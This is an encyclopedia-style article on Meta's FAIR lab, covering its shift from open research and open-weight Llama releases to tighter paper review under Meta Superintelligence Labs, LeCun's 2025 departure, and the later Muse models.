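# Meta's move from open research at FAIR to tighter paper review

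## FAIR and its open research, 2013 to 2024

Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) is the long-term AI research laboratory of Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR's first director, Yann LeCun, reported to Wang from then on, according to Fortune (2025). Later that year the news site The Information reported that FAIR's papers had to pass extra checks before release. Meta replied that it had not prevented anyone from publishing, according to heise online's *FAIR*. The two sides have disagreed since about how much changed, which depends partly on what FAIR had originally promised.

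### The founding

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the lab on 9 December 2013 under the name Facebook AI Research. Lever (2013), in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*, reported for the news agency AFP that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, had told investors in October about a new working group that would do AI research with the knowledge people shared on Facebook. LeCun was a professor at New York University (NYU) and had developed the convolutional network, a design that lets computers recognise images. In December he told The Daily Beast that the lab began after Facebook hired one of his former students, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, from Google. By his account, Ranzato quickly got good results on problems the company cared about, which impressed Zuckerberg and convinced him it was time for a research lab. Until then Facebook had worked mostly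 on short-term technology and products.

The conditions LeCun described soon after his appointment concerned his academic life. He told Ball, who interviewed him for NYU, that he had at first turned Facebook down and suggested other candidates. When Zuckerberg phoned, LeCun said, "I'm not leaving NYU and I'm not leaving New York." Facebook agreed to both conditions. He kept his students and his teaching part-time, and the lab's New York office opened up the street from the university. *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013) reproduced his announcement, which covered the "ambitious, long-term goal" of major advances in AI and the NYU post he was keeping.

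Later accounts give openness a central role. In TNW's *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), LeCun said he had "somewhat of a carte blanche" to organise the lab, and TNW added that he immediately made open research the cornerstone of his plans. For the lab's tenth anniversary, Meta (2023) recalled Zuckerberg travelling to the field's main conference to recruit researchers, and called open science part of FAIR's "DNA". Both accounts rely on the recollections of people explaining their own lab's success.

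The lab's actions in its first eighteen months bear them out, though. In May 2014 LeCun said in a public question-and-answer session that Facebook used Torch, a free toolkit for machine learning, and would contribute to the public version; FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* records the exchange. Facebook did so in January 2015, releasing a set of Torch modules that were in some cases up to 23.5 times as fast as the best public code. It wrote that FAIR was "committed to open science and to open sourcing its tools". That June the lab opened a Paris office with a collaboration agreement with Inria, the French computer science institute. Facebook (2015) argued that an "open model" led to more innovation and helped everyone, including Facebook, move faster.

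### What the promise covered

Around the end of 2016, LeCun told an audience in London that publishing at FAIR was "not just a possibility, it's a requirement" (Shead, *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds might...*). His reason was hiring, because scientists build careers on their influence over other scientists, and an employer who forbids them to talk about their work will, in his words, "basically ruin their career". Apple, by contrast, kept its researchers quiet at the time. LeCun has since claimed that FAIR's example made other labs more open too.

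Most other statements of the policy allowed for exceptions. Silicon Republic's *Facebook opens AI research lab in Paris, first outside US* (2015) reported that Facebook would go on publishing all its findings. But the same year, in an interview for Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*, LeCun said "pretty much everything" was published and "a lot of" the code was open too. In December 2018 Facebook described teams that published "early and often" and opened their code, data and tools "where possible". TNW wrote in 2020 that almost all the work and most of the code were made public. Publication therefore seems to have been the strong default, with exceptions that were probably more common for code and data than for papers.

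The promise also applied to only one part of the company. FAIR had about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers when Popular Science visited. Separate groups, such as the one that ran Facebook's translation service, turned AI into products.

Joint university posts were the third element of FAIR's open research, after papers and code. They extended LeCun's own arrangement to other researchers. In July 2018 Facebook listed researchers who split their time between FAIR and a university, including Joelle Pineau at McGill and Devi Parikh at Georgia Tech. They could keep teaching and advising students "while publishing papers regularly". Facebook gave millions of dollars to the universities it had hired from, and raised the number of doctoral students at its Paris lab from 15 to 40. LeCun told GeekWire that the company was "not too possessive about IP" (intellectual property), so that people and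 ideas could move between the company and universities. Such an arrangement would be hard to run in secret, since doctoral students who cannot publish have trouble graduating or finding academic jobs.

### What Facebook gave away, and what it got

PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training neural networks, is the best-known product of the policy. A handful of FAIR researchers began it on top of Torch, and Facebook announced it in early 2017. Before PyTorch, Facebook's researchers and product engineers used different software, and a model that worked in the lab had to be moved from one to the other. The 2018 version combined the two. By then PyTorch was running in Facebook products with billions of users, and it had made one translation system 80 per cent faster, according to Facebook.

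Outsiders also worked on PyTorch. The Linux Foundation (2022), a non-profit that supports shared software projects, counted more than 2,400 contributors by September 2022. That month Meta gave up sole control and moved PyTorch to an independent foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022) listed AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as fellow board members, so several of Meta's direct competitors now help maintain a tool Meta depends on.

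"Mask R-CNN", which won the best paper award at a leading computer vision conference in 2017, describes a method for finding each object in a picture and marking exactly which pixels belong to it. FAIR then put the method into Detectron, a package of free code. Facebook built on the work to describe photos automatically for blind users and to detect objectionable content. In 2017 the company also released the code for FAISS, a library that searches very large collections for similar items, and the chip maker Nvidia built it into one of its own libraries. TNW reported that Facebook's uses for FAISS included recommending Instagram posts and catching extremist videos that someone had altered and posted again.

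Much of this comes from Facebook's own account of FAIR's fifth anniversary, which would be expected to feature successes. Not all of the gains depended on openness, either. Facebook could have used Mask R-CNN in its products without telling anyone how it worked, but the prize, the recruits it helped attract and the outside work on PyTorch did require openness.

In 2020, TNW asked LeCun about the worry that open research would help Facebook's rivals. He replied that a technology was worth most to whoever could deploy it at scale, and that competitors would struggle to match Facebook's ability to put it in front of its own users. He added that a lead over Google in any one technique was "never more than a few months". He thought Facebook was held back by science that nobody had yet done. This reasoning suited Facebook's business, since it sold advertising around its AI rather than the AI itself.

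### Papers, code and weights

These examples involve different kinds of release, and the later dispute often runs them together.

A paper describes a method and reports how well it worked. Readers can check the reasoning and use the idea, but they have to write their own program unless the code is also released. For a small model, the code is most of what they need, because anyone with suitable data and a decent graphics card can train the model.

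Training is the expensive part of making a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The largest model in Meta's first Llama family took about three weeks to train on 2,048 high-end graphics processors. Training produces the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and adapt it to new tasks without repeating the training. However, they cannot tell from the weights what data the model was trained on or which experiments failed during its development.

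A company can therefore publish a detailed paper without releasing the model's weights, or release the weights and reveal little about how it made them. Its rules for reviewing papers are separate from its policy on releasing models. FAIR did release trained models in its early years, including translation models with its fairseq toolkit, but these cost little to make compared with the models that followed.

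### Llama

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Zuckerberg wanted Meta to have its own language model. According to Futurism, LeCun later told the Financial Times that he agreed to build one on the condition that it would be open source and free.

The first release fell short of that condition. In February 2023 Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta published *LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models*, which presented four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, or weights. The 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was more than ten times larger. The paper was open in the way FAIR's earlier work had been. The team trained only on publicly available data and listed each source and its share. But researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later someone posted a download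 link on the message board 4chan, and the weights spread online. The licence still limited lawful use, but Meta no longer controlled who had the models.

LeCun, who appeared at the Paris technology fair VivaTech in June 2026 (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026), said there that Meta's leaders had met every week to argue over whether to release Llama 2 openly. He said that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued vehemently for release. Zuckerberg eventually said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how," according to LeCun's account as quoted in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

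LeCun was recalling the decision three years later, as someone on the winning side, and he doesn't say who argued against release or why. His account is still more believable than Meta's claim, a few months after the launch, that "all of Meta leaned into our open source strategy". If LeCun is right, people at Meta disagreed about open weights from the start, and Zuckerberg made the decision himself.

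Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and businesses could use it for free. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, and in July Llama 3.1 added a much larger model with 405 billion parameters. That month Zuckerberg argued for releasing models openly in an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Dataconomy later contrasted that title with his silence on the subject in 2025.

| Release | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Main terms for the weights |
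| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Non-commercial research only, on application |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | Commercial use allowed; companies with more than 700 million monthly users at release need Meta's permission; no use of outputs to improve other language models |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | 8, 70 | As for Llama 2, plus a duty to display "Built with Meta Llama 3" |
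| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | Outputs may improve other models, if their names begin with "Llama"; the 700 million limit stays |

The 700 million threshold affected only a few companies, nearly all of them Meta's largest rivals, and the licence was generous for start-ups and universities. Between 2023 and 2024, Meta became more open with its weights but less open about its training data, an important part of the science. The first Llama paper had named its data sources. The Llama 2 paper mentioned only a new mix of publicly available sources. The long Llama 3 paper explained the training in great detail and broke the data down by type, such as code or mathematics, but did not name the sources.

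The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to Llama on two grounds. The first is its licence. Open-source software must be free for anyone to use for any purpose, so the user threshold and Meta's list of forbidden uses rule Llama out. The second is its training data. In October 2024 the organisation added a definition for AI, which also requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Fortune (2024) noted in December that Llama did not qualify, and heise online gives the missing data information as one reason. Outsiders can modify Llama but cannot rebuild it or examine what it learned from, so "open weights" is a more accurate name than "open source" for what Meta offered.

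By this time, work on Llama had largely moved out of FAIR. Meta credited its generative AI and product teams with turning the early research into products, and LeCun has said, according to The Decoder, that he had almost nothing to do with the language models after the first one. He took part in the Llama 2 debate as an advocate. At the end of 2024, FAIR's researchers were publishing papers while a different part of Meta was giving away the company's most valuable models. The leaders of that group sounded as committed to openness as LeCun. "It's ridiculous for me to think of a world where we enclose AI," Manohar Paluri, a vice president of generative AI engineering, told a Fortune conference that December.

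## The 2025 paper review rule and LeCun's departure

FAIR was already losing people when Meta began to reorganise its AI work in 2025. Joelle Pineau, who headed the lab, announced at the start of April that she was resigning and would leave at the end of May. Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025) described her departure as coming "at a time of intense competition" in AI. She wrote that she was making way for others to carry on the work, but heise online was unsure why she was leaving.

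At least eight top researchers had left in the previous year, according to Fortune (2025). One former employee told the magazine that the lab had been "dying a slow death", and other former members of FAIR felt similarly. LeCun, who ran the lab while Meta looked for a successor, replied that this was "most definitely not the death of FAIR". He called it a "new beginning", as Fortune (2025) recalled in June. People who have quit a lab and the man who founded it are both likely to exaggerate. Still, the former staff's main complaint, as Fortune later summarised it, was that Meta had put commercially focused AI teams ahead of long-term research. They made this complaint two months before Wang arrived, and well before anyone reported a new rule on papers.

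In May Meta gave Pineau's job to Robert Fergus, a research director at Google DeepMind who had worked at Meta before. Briefly's *Meta taps former Google DeepMind director to lead its AI research lab*, which condenses a TechCrunch story, mentions a "mass exodus" from FAIR. Some of the researchers who left FAIR went to start-ups and others to Meta's own generative AI group.

### The reorganisation

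Meta also released Llama 4 in April, and *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reported a "cool reception". By then the generative AI group, rather than FAIR, was responsible for Llama, but the model's failure set off the changes that reached FAIR a few months later. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Zuckerberg had been really upset and "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this". Zuckerberg then sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, LeCun added, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*, which reproduces the remarks.

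Chris Cox, the chief product officer, announced the first reshuffle in a memo to staff on 27 May. It split most of the company's AI work between two teams. One would handle products such as the Meta AI assistant. The other, AGI Foundations, would handle Llama and work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that is as capable as a person.) FAIR remained separate from both, as Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported.

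That structure lasted about three months. In June, Meta made its deal with Scale AI and Wang joined the company. Zuckerberg also discussed buying the AI companies Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity. By 30 June he had put Wang in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). In *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Goldman (2025) described MSL as a bet on capital, talent and computing power. FAIR was an odd fit for a division with that name, because it had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence and LeCun avoided even the term AGI.

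In late July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of the new group. Zhao had worked on the original ChatGPT and had joined from OpenAI in June, according to *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025). Some people took this to mean that he had replaced LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that he was still chief scientist of FAIR (WIRED, 2025). He did keep that role, but Zhao was now the scientist who set the direction for Meta's most important models. A few days after Zhao's appointment, Zuckerberg published his "Personal Superintelligence" letter, saying Meta would be careful about what it open-sourced.

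In an August memo, Wang changed FAIR's role, closed the AGI unit and organised MSL into four parts: FAIR; TBD Lab, a small group working on large models; a team for product-focused research; and a team for infrastructure. FAIR would remain the main research hub and develop ideas that Meta could later use to train larger models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*. LeCun, who had reported to Cox, now reported to the 28-year-old Wang. The Decoder treated the new reporting line as part of the August changes, while Fortune dated it from Wang's arrival in June.

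Under the old arrangement, a FAIR paper was the finished product, and any use elsewhere in Meta was a bonus. The August memo gave FAIR an internal customer for its research. Ideas good enough to improve Meta's next large model would also interest OpenAI or Google, so Meta now had the most reason to hold back the lab's best results, whether or not the memo mentioned publication.

### The extra review

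In early October, The Information reported that Meta had changed FAIR's publishing rules "in recent weeks". Its reporters, Kalley Huang and Cory Weinberg, relied on unnamed sources and said how many supported each claim.

| What The Information reported | Its stated basis |
| --- | --- |
| FAIR's research would have to go through additional review before publication | Two people familiar with the matter |
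| Some members of FAIR saw this as a new restriction on their freedom to share research outside Meta | Six people familiar with the matter |
| Meta had pushed FAIR to contribute to products and spend less time on sharing research externally | None given; the reporters state it themselves |
| In September LeCun talked to colleagues about possibly giving up his post as chief scientist of FAIR | Two of these sources |

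Other outlets blurred these distinctions within days. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* cited six people as sources for the rule itself, though only two insiders had confirmed it. It also called the review "stricter", where The Information had called it additional. heise online wrote that LeCun had considered leaving Meta, but The Information mentioned only leaving his post as chief scientist. Sherwood News stayed closer to The Information's wording, describing "a new layer of review".

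There is fairly good evidence that Meta added an extra review, but not for its details. Two sources are enough for a careful newspaper to print a story, and these two described a specific change at a time when the company was visibly moving in the same direction. The six people also described how colleagues felt about the change, which would be strange if there had been no change.

In response, a Meta spokesperson told The Information that research was a main pillar of MSL and that Meta had not prevented researchers from publishing. The exact wording is uncertain because heise online's English report of the reply is translated from German. In heise's account, the spokesperson did not deny that FAIR's papers now faced another check.

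Both accounts can be true. A company can add a review and still approve every paper. It can also ask researchers to remove a section, or delay a paper until the model it describes has shipped, and still say accurately that it prevented nobody from publishing. Researchers may respond by not submitting work they expect to cause trouble, so that work is never refused. The rule was also only a few weeks old when the spokesperson spoke, so Meta may not have had time to reject anything.

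The word "additional" also suggests that FAIR's papers went through some internal review before 2025. Most large companies check research for legal and privacy problems before publication, and Facebook's earlier promise to open its code and data "where possible" implies that someone decided what was possible. The FAIR members were objecting to an increase in review, but the size of that increase is unclear because Meta has not published the rule. It has not disclosed the criteria, the usual waiting time, how many papers it has refused or altered, or who reviews them. A fellow FAIR scientist would be a very different reviewer from a manager at TBD Lab. The Information's description would fit either a two-day check for trade secrets or a three-month hold on anything useful for training language models.

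LeCun gave the best first-hand evidence in December 2025, while Meta still employed him. On episode 20 of the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, he said that FAIR now put less emphasis on publication, took on shorter-term projects and gave more help to the team building language models. This matches The Information's unsourced claim, and LeCun was in a position to know. He had already announced that he was leaving, so he had less to lose by being frank and perhaps more reason to be critical. His account is good evidence that FAIR's priorities changed, but it does not show how the review worked or that Meta blocked any particular paper.

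### Job cuts and departure

On 22 October, about three weeks after the story on the review, Wang announced that Meta would cut around 600 jobs in its AI division. He told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person would be "more load-bearing". According to R&D World, people inside Meta considered the AI unit "bloated". Those who lost their jobs lost access to internal systems immediately, though their formal last day was 21 November. They received 16 weeks' severance pay, plus two weeks for each year of service.

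The cuts spared TBD Lab, so they fell on the rest of the division, including FAIR. Zuckerberg had spent the summer offering some researchers as much as $100 million for a single year, according to WIRED's reporting as cited by R&D World. Money was evidently not the main constraint. Meta was moving money from broad research and product work to a small group that trained large models, and FAIR's researchers probably learned more about their standing from this shift than from the new paper review rule.

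The Financial Times reported on 11 November that LeCun planned to leave and was in early talks to raise money for a start-up. He confirmed his departure in a memo to colleagues eight days later, saying he would leave at the end of the year and start a new company. Meta planned to partner with the start-up, though the two sides were still settling the details, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

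### Why LeCun left

The tighter review may have contributed to LeCun's departure, but the reports do not establish that he left because of it. The Information's sources said the changes at FAIR bothered LeCun enough to make him think about quitting, but those changes included the push towards products as well as the review. The Decoder's summary of the same report adds Zhao's appointment as a partial cause. Giving up a title, which LeCun was considering in September, is also a smaller step than resigning to start a company, as he did in November.

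Of the possible causes of LeCun's departure, the new reporting line best fits his later remarks. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (2025) drew attention to it as soon as news of his exit broke. In the January interview with the Financial Times, LeCun acknowledged that Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know, but said he had "no experience with research or how you practice research", or of what researchers would find "attractive or repulsive". He also predicted that more people would leave. LeCun had argued since 2016 that a ban on publishing drives scientists away, so his remark about what repels researchers may well have been partly about publishing, though he was speaking of Wang's background in general.

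LeCun's scientific disagreement with Meta was much older. He had long doubted that large language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and he wanted to work on what he calls world models, systems that learn from video and spatial data how the world behaves so that they can predict what will happen next. He has said they may take about a decade to mature. This disagreement alone cannot explain when he left, because he held the same opinion while he stayed at Meta through the first three generations of Llama. Until 2025, though, FAIR could pursue its own ideas while another group built the language models. After August of that year, its role was to supply ideas for larger models, which LeCun thought were the wrong route to human-level AI. The lab was also moving to shorter projects, which left no obvious place for a ten-year programme.

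LeCun was talking to investors by early November. Companies were bidding extraordinary sums for AI researchers that year, and a Turing Award winner with a distinctive research plan was in a good position to raise funds. Money was not necessarily why he left, but outside funding would let him continue the same research elsewhere, which most of his colleagues at FAIR could not easily do. Meta's plan to work with the new company suggests that the break was less bitter than some coverage implied. Politics may have added to the friction, since LeCun openly opposed Donald Trump while Zuckerberg was more willing to align with his administration, as The Decoder pointed out.

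LeCun's public accounts of Zuckerberg differ in emphasis. He told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg lost faith in his AI staff after Llama 4 in 2025 and handed control to Wang, a newcomer without research experience. At VivaTech in June 2026, he recalled Zuckerberg listening to a long internal argument over Llama 2 in 2023 and deciding in favor of openness. The accounts are compatible because they describe events two years apart. Together, they suggest that LeCun's influence at Meta depended heavily on Zuckerberg and shrank considerably once Zuckerberg had turned to Wang. By the time LeCun gave either account, he was running a company that might want to hire the same researchers as Meta, which is a reason to discount his verdict on Wang somewhat.

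LeCun most likely left because Meta rebuilt its AI division around language models, and he no longer had the freedom or the standing to work on anything else there. The review rule was probably one irritation among several. There is no public evidence that he would have stayed without it.

### FAIR after LeCun

Fergus had led FAIR since May 2025, so LeCun's exit did not leave the lab without a head. LeCun was its chief scientist and, in 2025, ran it only in the weeks after Pineau's resignation, though several reports that year described him as running it. Fergus was still head of FAIR in late June 2026, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

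The same story covered Meta's hiring of Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the AI security start-up Virtue AI, along with other members of their team. The hires caused some confusion about who was leading Meta's research. Song became vice president of AI research, a title Pineau had once held, and *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) introduced her as the company's research chief. But she did not take over FAIR. According to an internal post that Axios saw, Song and Li would report to Nat Friedman, another MSL executive, and only Koyejo would report to Fergus.

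On 2 October 2026, a little over three months after the hiring became public, Meta said it was letting go the employees it had taken on from Virtue AI. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, blamed clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He added that MSL remained focused on AI safety. If Koyejo was among those who left, FAIR lost a senior recruit, but Fergus had not come from Virtue AI and the decision did not affect his post.

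It is unclear whether FAIR's papers still have to pass the additional review. A steady flow of new papers would not show that the review had ended, since each paper could have passed it before publication.

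## Meta's reasons for holding back research and models

Meta has not published its review rule, so outsiders have to infer the reasons for it from press reports and Zuckerberg's statements about models. These sources contain separate arguments about competitors, products and safety.

| Argument | Who made it | What it concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing work helps competitors | The Information's reporters, explaining Meta's pressure on FAIR | Research papers |
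| | Zuckerberg, speaking to investors in July 2025 | Very large models |
| A company's lab should contribute to its products | The Information's reporters, describing the same pressure | How FAIR's researchers spend their time |
| Superintelligence raises new safety concerns | Zuckerberg, in his letter of July 2025 and to investors the same day | What Meta open-sources |

The reported reasons for the paper rule are competition and products, but these are not Meta's own words. The Information wrote that sharing research externally "can help the company's competitors" but named no source for the remark.

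Zuckerberg's safety argument was about open-sourcing, and when he expanded on it for investors he talked about models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its policy on the risks of advanced models, mentions FAIR as part of the company's long record of open-sourcing research. Someone at Meta may have made a safety case for reviewing papers too, which would be easy to do because a paper can explain how to defeat a model's safeguards. Zuckerberg did not make that case in his letter, so the letter is not a defence of the rule.

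### Competition

In July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research", as it would for companies with closed models. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* quotes the passage and gives his reason, that Meta did not depend on selling access to models. The company made most of its money from advertising.

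A year later, a JPMorgan analyst asked him whether his thinking had changed. According to the call transcript (Meta, 2025), he said it hadn't particularly. Meta had always released some models and kept others, and he expected it to continue doing both. But he said some models were now so big that few others could use them, and Meta would have to "wrestle with" whether sharing them was useful or was "primarily helping competitors". He also raised safety as a separate concern that would arise as Meta approached "real superintelligence".

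Zuckerberg was right that Meta had never released everything, since FAIR's promise had always allowed exceptions. His point about size was harder to reconcile with Meta's record, because in 2024 the company had released the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which was far too big for an ordinary computer. His concern about helping competitors was new.

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied how much this cost matters to companies. They start from a simple model in which a firm's research makes innovation cheaper for both the firm and its rival, and the rival's extra innovations cut into the firm's profits. The firm should add research only as long as the saving on its own innovations exceeds the cost of the research plus the profits lost to the rival.

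To test this, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer collected about 800,000 scientific papers by researchers at listed American companies from 1980 to 2015, and identified which of them companies had cited in patents (*Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, 2020). They counted a citation in a company's own patent as internal use and a citation in another company's patent as use by a rival, with more weight if the two companies sold similar products. They then followed 3,807 manufacturing firms over time to see how many papers each published after it, or its rivals, had used its earlier work.

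Firms published more after using their own research and less after rivals used it. For an average firm, one extra citation in its own patents was associated with about 0.3 more papers a year, and one extra citation by a rival with about 0.2 fewer. Stock market investors also valued a firm's research more highly when the firm used it and less highly when rivals did.

A promising new field may lead a firm and its rivals to publish and patent more at the same time, so a simple comparison could mislead. The estimates above therefore use differences in research tax credits, which make it cheaper for some rivals to invent than for others. This correction roughly doubled the estimated effect of rivals on a firm's publishing. Arora and colleagues still do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

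The study supports the competition argument in general, but it fits Meta's case imperfectly. It covers only manufacturers, not internet companies, and an AI lab can copy a method from a paper without filing a patent. It also measures research by published papers, so a firm that closed half its lab would look the same in the data as one that kept half its research secret. The results therefore suggest that use by rivals discourages firms from doing or publishing research, but not that an extra review is a good response.

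Patent citations suggest that Meta's paper review should be narrow. Among firms whose papers were cited at all, other companies' patents cited each firm's papers 8.6 times a year on average, but only 3.1 times after weighting for overlap in products, so much of the outside use probably did the firm no harm. On this evidence, Meta would have a reasonable case for holding back a new way to train large language models, but a much weaker one for delaying FAIR's work in areas where its competitors don't sell anything.

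Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reportedly made a similar change several months before Meta did. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI, according to Fortune (2026), and that researchers needed several approvals before publishing, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), whereas only two people confirmed Meta's rule to The Information. One DeepMind researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google published that paper in 2017, and it helped a competitor,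 since OpenAI built its GPT models on the design it described. Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's own models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A review meant to protect trade secrets can thus also keep unflattering results from the public, though there is no evidence that Meta has used its review this way.

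How much Meta gains from secrecy depends on the value of a short lead. In 2020 LeCun had given the fact that such leads are short as a reason not to worry about rivals. In August 2026 Zuckerberg also wrote that companies copied innovations within months, but concluded that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was arguing against policies that would slow American labs, not for secrecy, but his reasoning also applies to papers. If two months matter that much, a company has good reason to delay a paper but less reason to suppress it permanently, because rivals will probably find the idea themselves.

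### Products

Meta's shareholders pay for FAIR and can reasonably expect its work to improve Meta's products. On its July 2025 earnings call, Meta forecast capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion for the year, and Susan Li, the finance chief, did not expect generative AI to contribute much revenue in 2025 or 2026. Zuckerberg called the spending a "massive bet" that had to lead to better products. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Meta's capital spending was $31.08 billion, leaving free cash flow of $784 million, according to the trade publication PPC Land. With spending this high and little revenue expected from generative AI in the near term, FAIR's freedom to choose its own projects was harder to defend than it had been in 2013.

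The manufacturing study gives this argument some support. Two kinds of internal use predicted more publishing: use of papers no more than five years old, and use in a firm's more valuable patents. Arora and colleagues infer that managers have to show that research is useful to the company to justify paying for it. They also cite Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in the 1970s. Many of its discoveries benefited Apple, Microsoft and 3Com, and people often blame that for the lab's eventual demise. But the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business, earned back the company's investment in the lab, at least for a time.

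But the products argument is about what researchers should work on, so it is a better defence of the August 2025 reorganisation than of the paper review. It can justify giving FAIR shorter projects or asking its staff to spend less time preparing work for outsiders. It does not explain why a finished paper should need another check, because the researchers have already done the work. The firms in the study also published more when they used their own research, so serving products does not require secrecy.

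### Safety in the July 2025 letter

On the morning of the investor call, Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which is on Meta's site. He wrote that Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns". He said Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He added that a free society required Meta to "empower people as much as possible".

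Zuckerberg's statement commits Meta to very little. He did not name the new concerns, say which models were too dangerous to release, or explain who would decide. His warning was about superintelligence, which he described as "in sight", and he didn't say whether it applied to the models Meta was then building.

Many readers nevertheless took the letter as a change of policy. Fortune (2025) read it as a warning that Meta's AI might soon be too powerful to leave open. A columnist at Advisor Perspectives (2025) thought it strongly hinted that Meta would close its "personal superintelligence" to outsiders, for business reasons as well as safety. Zuckerberg's answer on the investor call that afternoon supports the columnist's reading. He gave both reasons, applying the competitive one to models Meta was already building and the safety one to models closer to superintelligence.

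### The Muse models

The first big model Meta launched after the letter, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta introduced it in April 2026 as a private preview for selected partners and said it might open-source later versions, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*. *Life After Llama* observed that Meta was positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. By the summer, people were paying for access to the model, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026).

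Selling access to Muse Spark weakened Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that openness cost Meta little because it did not sell access to its models. Customers would have had less reason to pay for Muse Spark if they could download it. Advertising still brought in nearly all of Meta's money, so the loss would have been small, but Meta now had some of the same incentives as the closed companies Zuckerberg had contrasted it with.

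On 10 August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version* reported that the 30-billion-parameter model is small enough for a home computer with a single graphics card and that its Apache 2.0 licence is far more permissive than Llama's. Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it to learn from the larger Muse Spark. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta also planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Some coverage confused the two models. Oman Observer, for example, called Glimmer "nearly identical" to Muse Spark and said that Muse Spark would stay closed.

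Meta released the larger model's weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the model Meta had promised in August. It has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer, though it uses only 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertised that it would run on two linked Apple desktop computers. In 2025 Zuckerberg had questioned the point of sharing models too big for others to use, and this one is twice the size of the largest Llama 3.1.

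Meta still kept some advantages. Muse Spark Open's licence has "limited commercial terms", under which many developers, but apparently not all, can use the model for free. Meta also released the weights at least two months after the model went on the market. The news digest AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reported Meta as saying that Muse Spark Open was less capable than Muse Wonder, released earlier that week. Releasing a model once a stronger one is ready fits the competition argument, but the extra safety work may also have taken time, so the delay does not prove that competition was the reason.

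### The August 2026 letter

In *The Future is for Everyone*, a much longer letter published on the day of the Glimmer release, Zuckerberg argued that no single AI could serve everybody's conflicting interests, and that safety depended on a balance of power between many people with capable AI. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they could use it to fix the weaknesses. He described "the most dangerous scenario" as leading labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", even if they justified this as responsible.

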